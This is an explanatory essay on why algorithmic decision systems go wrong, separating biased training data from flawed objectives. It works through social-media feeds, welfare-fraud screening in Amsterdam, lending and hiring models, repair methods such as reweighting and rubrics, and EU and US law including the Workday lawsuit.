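Agan and colleagues describe the problem as one of training data. They think developers should give much more attention to which behaviours they train on, because clicks are an inaccurate record of what people want. This is the earlier argument that a wrong target is just inaccurate data, and feeds are one of the most persuasive cases for it. A hasty click seems to record a preference incorrectly, much as a misposted payment records a debt incorrectly.

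One proposed correction adjusts a post's score, which is the predicted chance that a user clicks on it, to reflect how much users say they value posts of that kind. From a small survey that measures this value on the same scale, the platform learns to predict how far it is above or below the score for each kind of post, and adds that difference to the score. Suppose a user says she values two friends' posts equally, at 0.25, but her predicted chance of clicking is 0.30 for the friend of her own race and 0.22 for the other. The corrections are −0.05 and +0.03, so both posts score 0.25.

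Adding the correction (u − c) to the click score c gives u, the score for stated preferences. The correction therefore changes the target from clicks to stated preferences, without identifying any errors in the click records. Clicks are still useful for making predictions, but the platform no longer counts a click as success.

The view that biased data is the problem is stronger if a company has already written down that it wants to show people what they would choose with time to think. Rushed clicks are then poor records of that target, and slower behaviour, such as writing a comment, may be a better record. Agan and colleagues suggest comparing quick and slow behaviours to estimate how far haste distorts each one. The company would still have to decide that the reflective choice is the one that counts. Agan and colleagues say that no one can know a person's "true" preferences for certain,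 and people may say in surveys that they want serious news because it sounds better than gossip.

X describes its feed algorithm's target as a weighted combination of engagement, and its records of engagement are presumably accurate, so any flaw is in its definition of success. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform with the same kind of flaw. Its ultimate goal, users' happiness, is the right one, but it uses session length as a proxy for happiness.

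### Advertising revenue

A simpler explanation for these feeds is profit. Platforms earn money from advertising, longer sessions mean more adverts, and companies may know that some of this time is worthless to their users. Kleinberg and colleagues call this a natural explanation and do not deny that it matters. They leave profit out of their model to show that the problem would persist without the profit motive.

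Their model also shows why it is hard for outsiders to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the platform in the example earns a fixed sum for each item viewed. It would choose five unwanted extras, because that produces the longest sessions, at 15 items. A platform that wanted happy users, but assumed that longer sessions meant happier users, would choose exactly the same feed. The audit of Twitter is also consistent with both explanations, since either kind of company would favour a ranking that keeps people on the platform longer.

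The two companies would respond differently to better information. If a reliable survey showed that the extra items were worthless, the well-meaning platform would remove all five, and the value of a visit would rise from 0 to 5. The other platform would lose a third of its revenue by doing the same, because sessions would shrink from 15 items to 10. From its owners' point of view, the engagement ranking may contain no mistake, as with the company that promoted people by predicted profit. They would need a reason besides the survey to change it, such as a legal duty or a fear of losing users who get nothing from their visits.

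The conflict may be milder for some changes than others. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, cite early evidence that moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes lower in a feed did not measurably reduce engagement. If that holds on real platforms, a company could make such a change without losing much advertising.

### Trials of feeds based on stated values

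Asking people about every post would be impractical, so researchers have tried asking about their general values instead. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a standard list of 19 values from psychology, including achievement, caring and pleasure. A large language model judged which values each post expressed. The researchers then reordered people's own X feeds according to how much weight each person gave to each value:

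score = Σ (weight the user gives a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

If a person gives caring a weight of 2 and achievement a weight of −1, a post about volunteering would move up their feed and a boast about a promotion would move down.

The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. In the first, the weight given to each value came from a questionnaire. In the second, people set the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw the reordered feed and the original without labels and tried to pick the one based on their values. They could tell the difference, though less reliably when they had combined several values. Across 188 reordered feeds, the average correlation with X's order was only 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking by values therefore produces a very different feed, but people's ability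 to recognise it doesn't show that they are better off with it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) came closer to measuring satisfaction. The researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant assembled a news feed for an imaginary person, a task the researchers chose because people might be less inclined to show off their good taste. Participants rated their feeds as more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement. They tried to balance accuracy and diversity of views with posts the imaginary person would enjoy.

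This is weak evidence that such feeds would work in practice, because people were rating their own creations on behalf of a fictional person. The researchers also excluded four volunteers whose behaviour already matched what they said they wanted, because the study examined how people understand the gap between the two, not how common it is. The interviews are more useful for showing what people would include in a definition of success if a platform asked them. Participants cared about trustworthiness and diversity, but they did not want to give up entertainment or relevance.

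Neither trial tested whether people who used such a feed for weeks would be happier, better informed or less hostile to their opponents, or showed whether they would keep using it when a more compulsive feed was easily available. The team behind the 715-person study has built a browser extension that reorders feeds by a user's stated values. Its first author, Ziv Epstein, told Stanford HAI that the extension is not a cure-all and might do little more than echo people's tastes, which is similar to the side effect Milli and colleagues found. The team also proposes feeds that favour values shared by people on opposing sides. Such a feed would weigh the health of public debate as well as what each user wants, so someone other than the user would have to help choose the weights.

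## Which repairs work for which fault

A feed that ranks posts by its users' values has a different objective from one that ranks them by clicks, and more click data would not turn one into the other. Repairs to other algorithms can fail for the same reason. One example is the clinic that chooses patients for a nurse's help by their predicted costs, where group B's care costs a quarter less per illness than group A's. If this is because doctors have never diagnosed a quarter of group B's illnesses and so spend nothing on them, the clinic has both faults: a poor target and incomplete records of illness.

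The table shows how many illnesses a patient needs to qualify for help after each repair. If the clinic changes its target to illness, any patient with six illnesses on file qualifies.

| Repair | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 |
| Ten times as many cost records | 6 | 8 |
| Missing diagnoses added to past files, target still cost | 6 | 8 |
| Target changed to recorded illnesses, diagnoses still missing | 6 | 8 |
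| Target changed and missing diagnoses added | 6 | 6 |

Adding more cost records improves the model's predictions of cost, but cost is still lower for group B. Changing the target doesn't help by itself, because someone in group B needs eight illnesses for six to appear in the files. Two of these repairs work well together, but a manager who tried any one on its own might conclude that it was useless.

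### More cases, new weights and better labels

Collecting more cases helps when a group has too few in the training data, but not when the group's labels are wrong. It can also be expensive. For example, a lender can get repayment records for the kinds of people it usually rejects only by lending to some of them and accepting the losses.

Reweighting is cheaper because it uses the existing files and makes some count for more than others. Of the lender's 1,000 files on group B, 145 record defaults, and 45 of those are errors. If the program counts each of B's recorded defaults as 0.69 of a case and each of its repayments as 1.05, B's weighted default rate falls to its true rate of 10%, the same as A's. But group C also has 145 defaults on file, all real. The same weights would lower C's rate to 10% when its true rate is 14.5%, and the lender would lose money on the loans. The files for B and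 C look identical, so the lender needs outside evidence to know which group to reweight. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that earlier methods that reweight data or adjust for label errors rely on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels.

Correcting the labels avoids this guesswork. The lender could compare B's 145 recorded defaults with bank statements and find the 45 mistakes. This is much less work than checking all 1,000 files, but it would miss any defaults recorded as repayments. An engineer can often reweight data without approval, but correcting labels requires a budget and access to other records, which a manager usually has to approve.

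### Amsterdam's reweighted welfare algorithm

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a system it used on real people. Caseworkers in the city can send suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city built an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors.

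The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists obtained the model and had the city run their tests on its data. Their figures for the first version show how much a judgment of the model's fairness depends on the measure used.

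| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. If the true rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot equalise all four. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

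By that measure, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. To correct this, the developers reweighted past cases. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other applications. In tests of the new version, the gap had almost disappeared, but the model had become less fair to full-time parents. The city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

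In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check. The first version of the model had been biased against men and non-Dutch people, but this one wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The model flagged too many applications because over half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A higher cut-off would have fixed the over-flagging.

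Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. Reweighting changed how much each past judgement counted, but not whether the judgement was right. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others, so the model may have learned from their mistakes. But the first version learned from the same files and was biased in the opposite direction. There were so few applications that some of the change may also be chance. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, which is more favourable than the journalists', the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The pilot is good evidence that a reweighted model can pass its tests and still disappoint in use, but weak evidence about the cause.

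### Leaving out misleading features

When nobody can correct the labels or replace the target, removing a feature may reduce the harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gives a condition under which this works, using the example of a model that predicts arrests although courts care about crime.

Suppose police make an arrest for one offence in five in a heavily policed district, and for one in ten elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, each have two past arrests, so the first has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. If the average is 8 in both places and people tend to move halfway back towards it, they will commit 9 and 14 more offences, leading to 1.8 and 1.4 arrests. A model that uses where they live to predict arrests will give the first person the higher score, although the second is likely to commit more crime. A model without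 that feature will score them equally, which is a smaller error.

In general, a feature Z does harm if, among people who are alike in the other features X, it is linked to the label in one direction and to the outcome of interest in the other:

sign of Cov(Y*, Z \| X) = −sign of Cov(Ỹ, Z \| X)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If this condition holds and the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error on the outcome of interest or leaves it unchanged. If the errors in the label are random and unrelated to the features, leaving features out never helps.

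The method is hard to apply because the files show how Z relates to the label but not to the outcome of interest. The researchers tried it on 25,918 felony arrests, for which they had to simulate who really reoffended. Leaving out the district helped if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but keeping it helped if they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They suggest collecting true outcomes for a small sample, which might be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features to drop.

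A simple cost model that left out past spending and demographic details did better than a complex one on health data. It also enrolled more black patients at every programme size. The data recorded illness as well as spending, so nobody had to simulate the true outcome. Simplifying the model made a flawed target less harmful without changing the target, so an engineer could do it even if the hospital insisted on predicting cost.

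### Scoring applications against a rubric

Isley and colleagues start with no features and add only those that experts consider relevant, rather than searching for features to remove.

The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct and then added bias. Each man's score rose by a random amount that averaged b points, and each woman's fell by a similar amount, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores and checked whom each model would admit if it took the top 20%.

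The usual way to feed such documents to a model is to turn them into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures the content of a text. These embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. Given one man and one woman at random, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. To measure bias, the researchers changed names, pronouns and similar cues in each application and compared the scores of the male and female versions. Their theory predicts that

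male advantage = advantage without added bias + 2b × d

where d is how much the change of cues raises the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant is a man. They put d at 0.91 and the first term at −0.64, so when b is 2.5, the male version should score about 3.9 points higher. At that level, the model admitted almost no women.

The researchers developed the rubric with the admissions staff. It contained 396 criteria, covering areas such as coursework, work experience and referees' comments. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each criterion. A model trained on these scores showed virtually no bias between male and female versions of the applications, however much bias the researchers had added to the labels. The classes it selected were also the most balanced and had the highest original scores.

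Three other methods did worse:

- Removing gender cues from the documents before making the embeddings left enough traces for a model to identify the man in a pair 81% of the time. With the rubric, the figure was 62%.
- Adjusting the embeddings until they were uncorrelated with gender pushed the model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers, even though the women in this pool were somewhat better qualified.
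- Averaging the scores of each applicant's male and female versions penalised women, because the model slightly favoured them before the researchers added any bias, and the averaging took this away.

The experiment favoured the rubric in two ways. The added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric barely records, and the "correct" scores came from the same admissions office that helped to write the criteria. When the researchers instead added a bonus for studying economics, business or engineering, which the rubric did record, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew. The experiment also shows only that the method can recover the officers' judgement, not that those officers choose the students who will do best. But a rubric also makes staff discuss what they are looking for, a benefit that the experiment didn't measure. Better data cannot settle how much leadership experience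 should count, for example, and Isley and colleagues note that there is no agreed answer.

### Repairs to the objective

The most direct way to repair an objective is to change the target, as in the care-management study. This requires a record of something closer to the outcome of interest, and the new target may have its own problems. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by the years of life a transplant would add. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after themselves. This was one reason the proposal failed.

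Combining several targets makes sense when each captures part of the outcome. Coots and colleagues describe, for example, how researchers later broadened the Framingham score to cover stroke, heart failure and peripheral artery disease. Somebody then has to decide how much each condition counts. Combining targets fails if they all err in the same direction. If the clinic added specialist visits to its cost measure, group B would still rank too low, since people without a diagnosis seldom see a specialist.

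A longer time horizon captures effects that appear late, such as the kidney failure that a one-year cost model leaves out, but the outcomes take longer to observe. A lender that wants to predict default over ten years must train its model on loans that are at least ten years old, and the economy may have changed since those loans were made.

Limits instead rule out certain decisions whatever the score. The British lender that charged 663% interest could refuse new loans to anyone who had not repaid the last one. It would have much less to gain from a customer like Tom, who took out loan after loan, but it would also turn away some people who faced a second real emergency. A limit is easy to check and doesn't require anyone to quantify the harm it prevents, but whoever sets it has to foresee that harm.

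Whoever is responsible for the organisation's goals must approve all these changes. An engineer at the lender can find out that ranking customers by long-run profit gives a different order from ranking them by early default, but only managers or owners can decide to give up some of that profit for the customers' benefit. In government, elected officials or people who answer to them should make the decision. Wang and colleagues argue that agencies often don't notice that they are delegating policy when they buy a predictive system. For example, American courts use COMPAS, but a private company chose what the system predicts.

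The people an algorithm affects seldom have any such authority, even when the organisation consults them. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed features such as age in response, and continued. The council could therefore influence what data the model used but not whether the city should have the model. That decision fell to Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, who ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

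Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, proposed changing the objective to finding people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Such an algorithm might use much of the same data, and its mistakes would do less damage, since a wrongly flagged person would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

### Fairness constraints and less discriminatory models

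Developers often try to repair unfair results without identifying which fault caused them. They keep the target and the data but require the model to meet a fairness constraint, such as refusing loans to the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turn this into a search for a better model. The idea comes from US discrimination law, but the search itself is a mathematical procedure. It looks for the rule with the smallest gap between groups, on condition that

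share of good borrowers refused ≤ the old model's share

share of defaulters approved ≤ the old model's share

The conditions protect the lender's profit, which in a simple lending business depends on these two kinds of error. Less discriminatory alternatives can exist because many rules often predict about equally well, and ordinary training picks one without measuring the gap. The program searches every rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. If it finishes, it either finds the least discriminatory rule of this type that meets the conditions or proves that none does.

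Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public data sets, using two kinds of original model and three sets of economic conditions. They found a less discriminatory rule every time, and the improvement held up on new cases in 15 of the 18. In one audit, the original model's refusal rates for good borrowers with and without thin credit files differed by 13.9 percentage points. The new rule cut the gap to 3.3 points. It also refused slightly fewer good borrowers overall (50.9% instead of 52.3%) and approved fewer defaulters (8.6% instead of 9.6%). Other gains were small, and several of the original gaps were under 1.5 points.

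The search is a useful repair for a model that discriminates needlessly, but every figure in it depends on the recorded labels. A rule that matched the lender's files perfectly would refuse the 100 recorded defaulters in group A and the 145 in group B. The files would show no good borrowers refused in either group, so the search would find no gap to reduce. But the rule would actually have refused 45 of B's 900 good borrowers, or 5%, and none of A's. The search can miss a wrong target in the same way. If the clinic's model predicted cost perfectly, it would make no errors for either group, but patients in B would still need eight illnesses to qualify.

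Some constraints don't use labels. For example, a lender could approve the same share of each group. This would get loans for group B, which deserves them, but also for group C, whose members default often enough to make the loans unprofitable. Coots and colleagues show how such a rule could harm the people it is meant to protect. A common guideline recommends a lung scan for anyone whose risk of lung cancer is above 2%, roughly the point where the benefits outweigh the costs. In one trial's data, 74% of black people and 62% of white people were above that level, compared with about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people. To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to raise the threshold for black people to about 2.6%, denying scans to some who would probably benefit. They would also have to lower it to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people, many of whom would have tests likely to do them more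 harm than good.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) concludes that measures of fairness can reveal a problem but should never serve as constraints. Narayanan also criticizes companies that sell hiring software for advertising their bias audits while avoiding independent tests of whether the software can identify good workers. One video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A program that scored applicants at random would pass many bias audits because it would treat every group alike. Coston similarly argues that when a model fails a test of what it predicts, its developers should reconsider the task rather than add a constraint.

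### Deciding without a prediction

Wang and colleagues question whether organisations should repair these systems at all. They criticise predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They list seven flaws in it, including mismatched targets and mismatched training data.

The other five flaws could remain even if a developer fixed both the training data and the definition of success. A correct prediction may not show what to do, since a student likely to leave college because they are moving to another city needs different help from one who is failing. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict with any data. A well-calibrated model cannot have equal error rates for groups in which the predicted outcome occurs at different rates. People often can't challenge a decision effectively, and offering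 them a proper appeal uses up the savings from automation. Finally, people change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues looked for the seven flaws in eight important systems, including COMPAS and the care-management algorithm, and found some evidence of all seven in each. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. In many cases the evidence is circumstantial, drawn from similar systems or the researchers' own reasoning, partly because companies disclose so little. It is a good reason to make developers prove that their systems work, but it doesn't show that every such system does more harm than good.

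Several alternatives to prediction have been suggested. A college could hold a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, and so at least admit how little anyone can predict. A government could use simple published categories, such as income and family size. An institution could also try to offer more help, so that it has less need to rank people. These options avoid some prediction errors, but they still require a definition of success. The college has to choose its minimum standard, and organised groups may lobby to have their members included in a favoured category.

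The main objection is that people make biased decisions too. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked in the Pulitzer Center article, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" The recruiters chose interviewees less successfully than a simulated algorithm did, which is another reason not to assume that human judgement is safer.

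The two sides are closer than they seem, because Wang and colleagues say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harm. Deciding that requires comparing the algorithm with whatever would replace it. Wang and colleagues would demand stronger proof when the stakes are high and people cannot go elsewhere, as in decisions about jail before trial, than when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, which few organisations do. It also promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but has postponed it several times.

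## What the law asks about data and objectives

Most repairs are voluntary. The law can require some, but it is usually more specific about data than about objectives. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is an early example. If a borrower disputes an item in a credit report, the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete anything it cannot verify. This could help the members of group B whose files show repaid loans as defaults. Members of group C have accurate files, so they have nothing to dispute, and the Act gives neither group a way to argue that the lender should predict something other than missed payments.

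### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess creditworthiness, filter job applications or target job adverts.

Article 10 requires their training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, act to reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. A lender whose data included group B's 45 wrong records would have to try to find and correct them.

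The Act regulates objectives less closely than data. Annex IV requires developers to state in a system's technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for", but it does not require the target to be a good one. The lender would have to write that its model predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind, and explain the model's main design choices.

If a European health authority used the care-management algorithm, its accurate cost records might well meet Article 10's standards for errors and representativeness. But Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". If a developer wrote that spending represents a patient's need for care, a reviewer could challenge that assumption. Article 9 also requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to health and fundamental rights, which could include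 the risk of overlooking sick patients. A regulator could therefore use these provisions against an algorithm that predicts the wrong thing, but would have to read them broadly.

No regulator has yet had to decide, because the high-risk rules are not in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time.

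Even the law's duties on data are vague. Ceccon and colleagues criticize it for leaving "completely undefined" how developers should show they have done enough to detect and reduce bias. Developers may focus on representativeness because it is easy to measure, although wrong labels did more damage in most of the settings the researchers tested.

### Social-media feeds and the Digital Services Act

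The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating an objective. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement can comply by saying so clearly. The largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't profile the user, but they can keep engagement ranking as the default.

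Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks that their design creates, including risks to mental health, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. A platform can break these rules even if all the data behind its feed is accurate.

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how its "addictive design" could harm users. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender system. In *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the law firm Schjødt understands the Commission to want TikTok to redesign these core features instead of offering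 users optional controls.

A second finding, in November, concerned "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing a user similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that when people repeatedly watch such videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) explains that the Commission objects that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risks of how its recommender works. The alleged fault is therefore in the recommender's objective, and more accurate viewing records would not correct it.

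Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that EU officials said they had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that one told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model". The officials also said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. TikTok disputes the November finding. It called the February one "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

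The DSA does not specify what a feed should maximise instead of engagement. TikTok might be able to satisfy the Commission by breaking up long runs of similar videos while still ranking the rest by how likely people are to watch them.

### Job-related targets in American law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, a hiring practice can break this law even if nobody intended to discriminate. An applicant must first show that a particular practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs but that the employer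 refuses to adopt.

*Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) describes a company that wanted to know which employees would stay longest and found that distance from home to work was a strong predictor. Because discrimination has shaped where people live in many American cities, a hiring model that used distance would probably put some racial groups at a disadvantage. Suppose the model shortlists 30% of white applicants and 18% of black applicants. The employer could defend it with records showing that people who live nearby stay longer. That defence would fail if the records were wrong. Even if they were right, an applicant could argue that length of service is a poor reason to choose people for this job.

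A court can consider that second argument, so the doctrine in principle covers the algorithm's objective. But federal guidelines issued in 1978 have given employers an advantage by letting them use length of service as a measure of success without a full job analysis, if they could show that it mattered in their workplace.

Barocas and Selbst thought the doctrine was the best hope for victims of data mining, but a weak one. Courts and the guidelines accept a practice as a business necessity if it predicts future employment outcomes, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. Barocas and Selbst write that unless someone can show that a correlation is spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even if the correlation reflects past prejudice.

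Kim makes a related criticism of the doctrine, which developed for tests of ability, so courts asked whether a test measured something the job required. A data-mining model uses whatever correlates with its target, without a theory of what the job requires. If "job related" just means correlated, every such model passes. Kim thinks it matters more whether the relationship is causal, and argues that the text of Title VII directly forbids classification schemes that worsen disadvantage by race or sex.

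A test of causation would exclude many accidental patterns, but it would not always show that an algorithm is predicting the wrong outcome. For example, a short commute may cause people to stay in a job, but an employer may still be wrong to value staying over doing the job well.

Kleinberg and colleagues are more hopeful about what a court can learn from a written objective, but they explicitly set aside whether the choice of objective is legally relevant. A court could find out what an employer was pursuing and still have no legal reason to object.

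### Changes to federal enforcement

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling them to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. A year before the order, the commission had filed a brief arguing that the software company Workday could be liable for discrimination in hiring, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes. Workers can still sue, but they have to pay for the lawyers and gather the evidence themselves.

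Regulators have made similar changes in lending. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage applicants, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act covers disparate impact.

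This retreat gives lenders less reason to look for less discriminatory models. It probably matters more for flawed objectives than for faulty records, because borrowers can still dispute mistakes in their credit reports but have few other ways to challenge a model's objective.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The lawsuit the agency supported is ongoing. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

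His complaint alleges both faults, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). It says that some of the algorithms were trained only on data about a company's existing employees, who may not resemble its applicants. It also says that one tool could detect which candidates an employer disfavoured and recommend fewer people like them, which would make the employer's preferences the tool's objective.

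In July 2024 the court let the disparate-impact claim continue. Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* quotes the court's reasoning, which relied on the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and the allegation of biased training data. The court also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. A company that only sold them a spreadsheet would not be liable as an agent, because a spreadsheet has no role in hiring decisions.

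To establish disparate impact, the plaintiffs do not have to say whether the data or the objective caused the disparity. The cause could matter later, if Workday or an employer has to justify the software.

Workday has told the court that it does not predict anyone's likelihood of success in a job. One of its features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". If Workday is right, there may be no performance forecast to check, and anyone defending the feature would have to show that those skills matter for the job.

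In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. An algorithm's objective is harder to challenge in an age claim than in a race or sex claim. Under the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Smith v. City of Jackson*, an employer can defend itself by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, even if it could have met its goals in a less harmful way.

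On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject proposed nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the three features at issue came from two companies and were trained on different data. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

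### Facebook's job adverts in the Netherlands and France

In 2025 two European equality bodies examined job adverts that reach one sex more than the other, the problem Lambrecht and Tucker had studied. In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for delivering job adverts discriminated by sex, and in October France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion. The campaign group Global Witness had run test adverts without targeting men or women, and Facebook had shown some of them, such as those for mechanics, mostly to men.

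Both decisions, which are not legally binding, concerned indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. EU law allows such a practice only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Neither body therefore had to find a mistake in Facebook's records. Both found that a system designed to show adverts to the people most likely to respond had divided job opportunities by sex. That is closer to a flawed objective than to biased data, though neither body separated the two faults. The system may also have learned from clicks that reflected stereotypes.

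### Should firms be free to choose their goals?

Courts have good reason to be cautious about judging objectives. A company usually knows its business better than a judge does, and reasonable people disagree about what makes a good employee or a good loan. One restaurant may want fast waiters and another friendly ones, and customers benefit from having both. If a court could reject any goal it thought unwise, firms could not tell in advance whether their models were lawful. A clear rule against data errors, such as recording repaid loans as defaults, is much easier to write.

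This is a strong argument against letting courts choose targets, but a weaker one against making firms justify harmful targets. Under disparate-impact law, an employer decides what a job involves and must justify a hiring practice only after someone has shown that it disadvantages a protected group.

The law can also limit the harm from a goal without forbidding the goal. In 2015 Britain capped the total interest and fees on short-term, high-cost loans at the amount borrowed. A lender there can still rank customers by predicted profit, but it can no longer make as much from each loan to someone like Tom.

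The case for letting employers choose their own definition of a good candidate also assumes that applicants can go elsewhere. Applicants rarely know what a screening program selects for, and the next company they apply to may use the same one. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. As more employers rely on the same definition, it becomes less like one firm's private choice.

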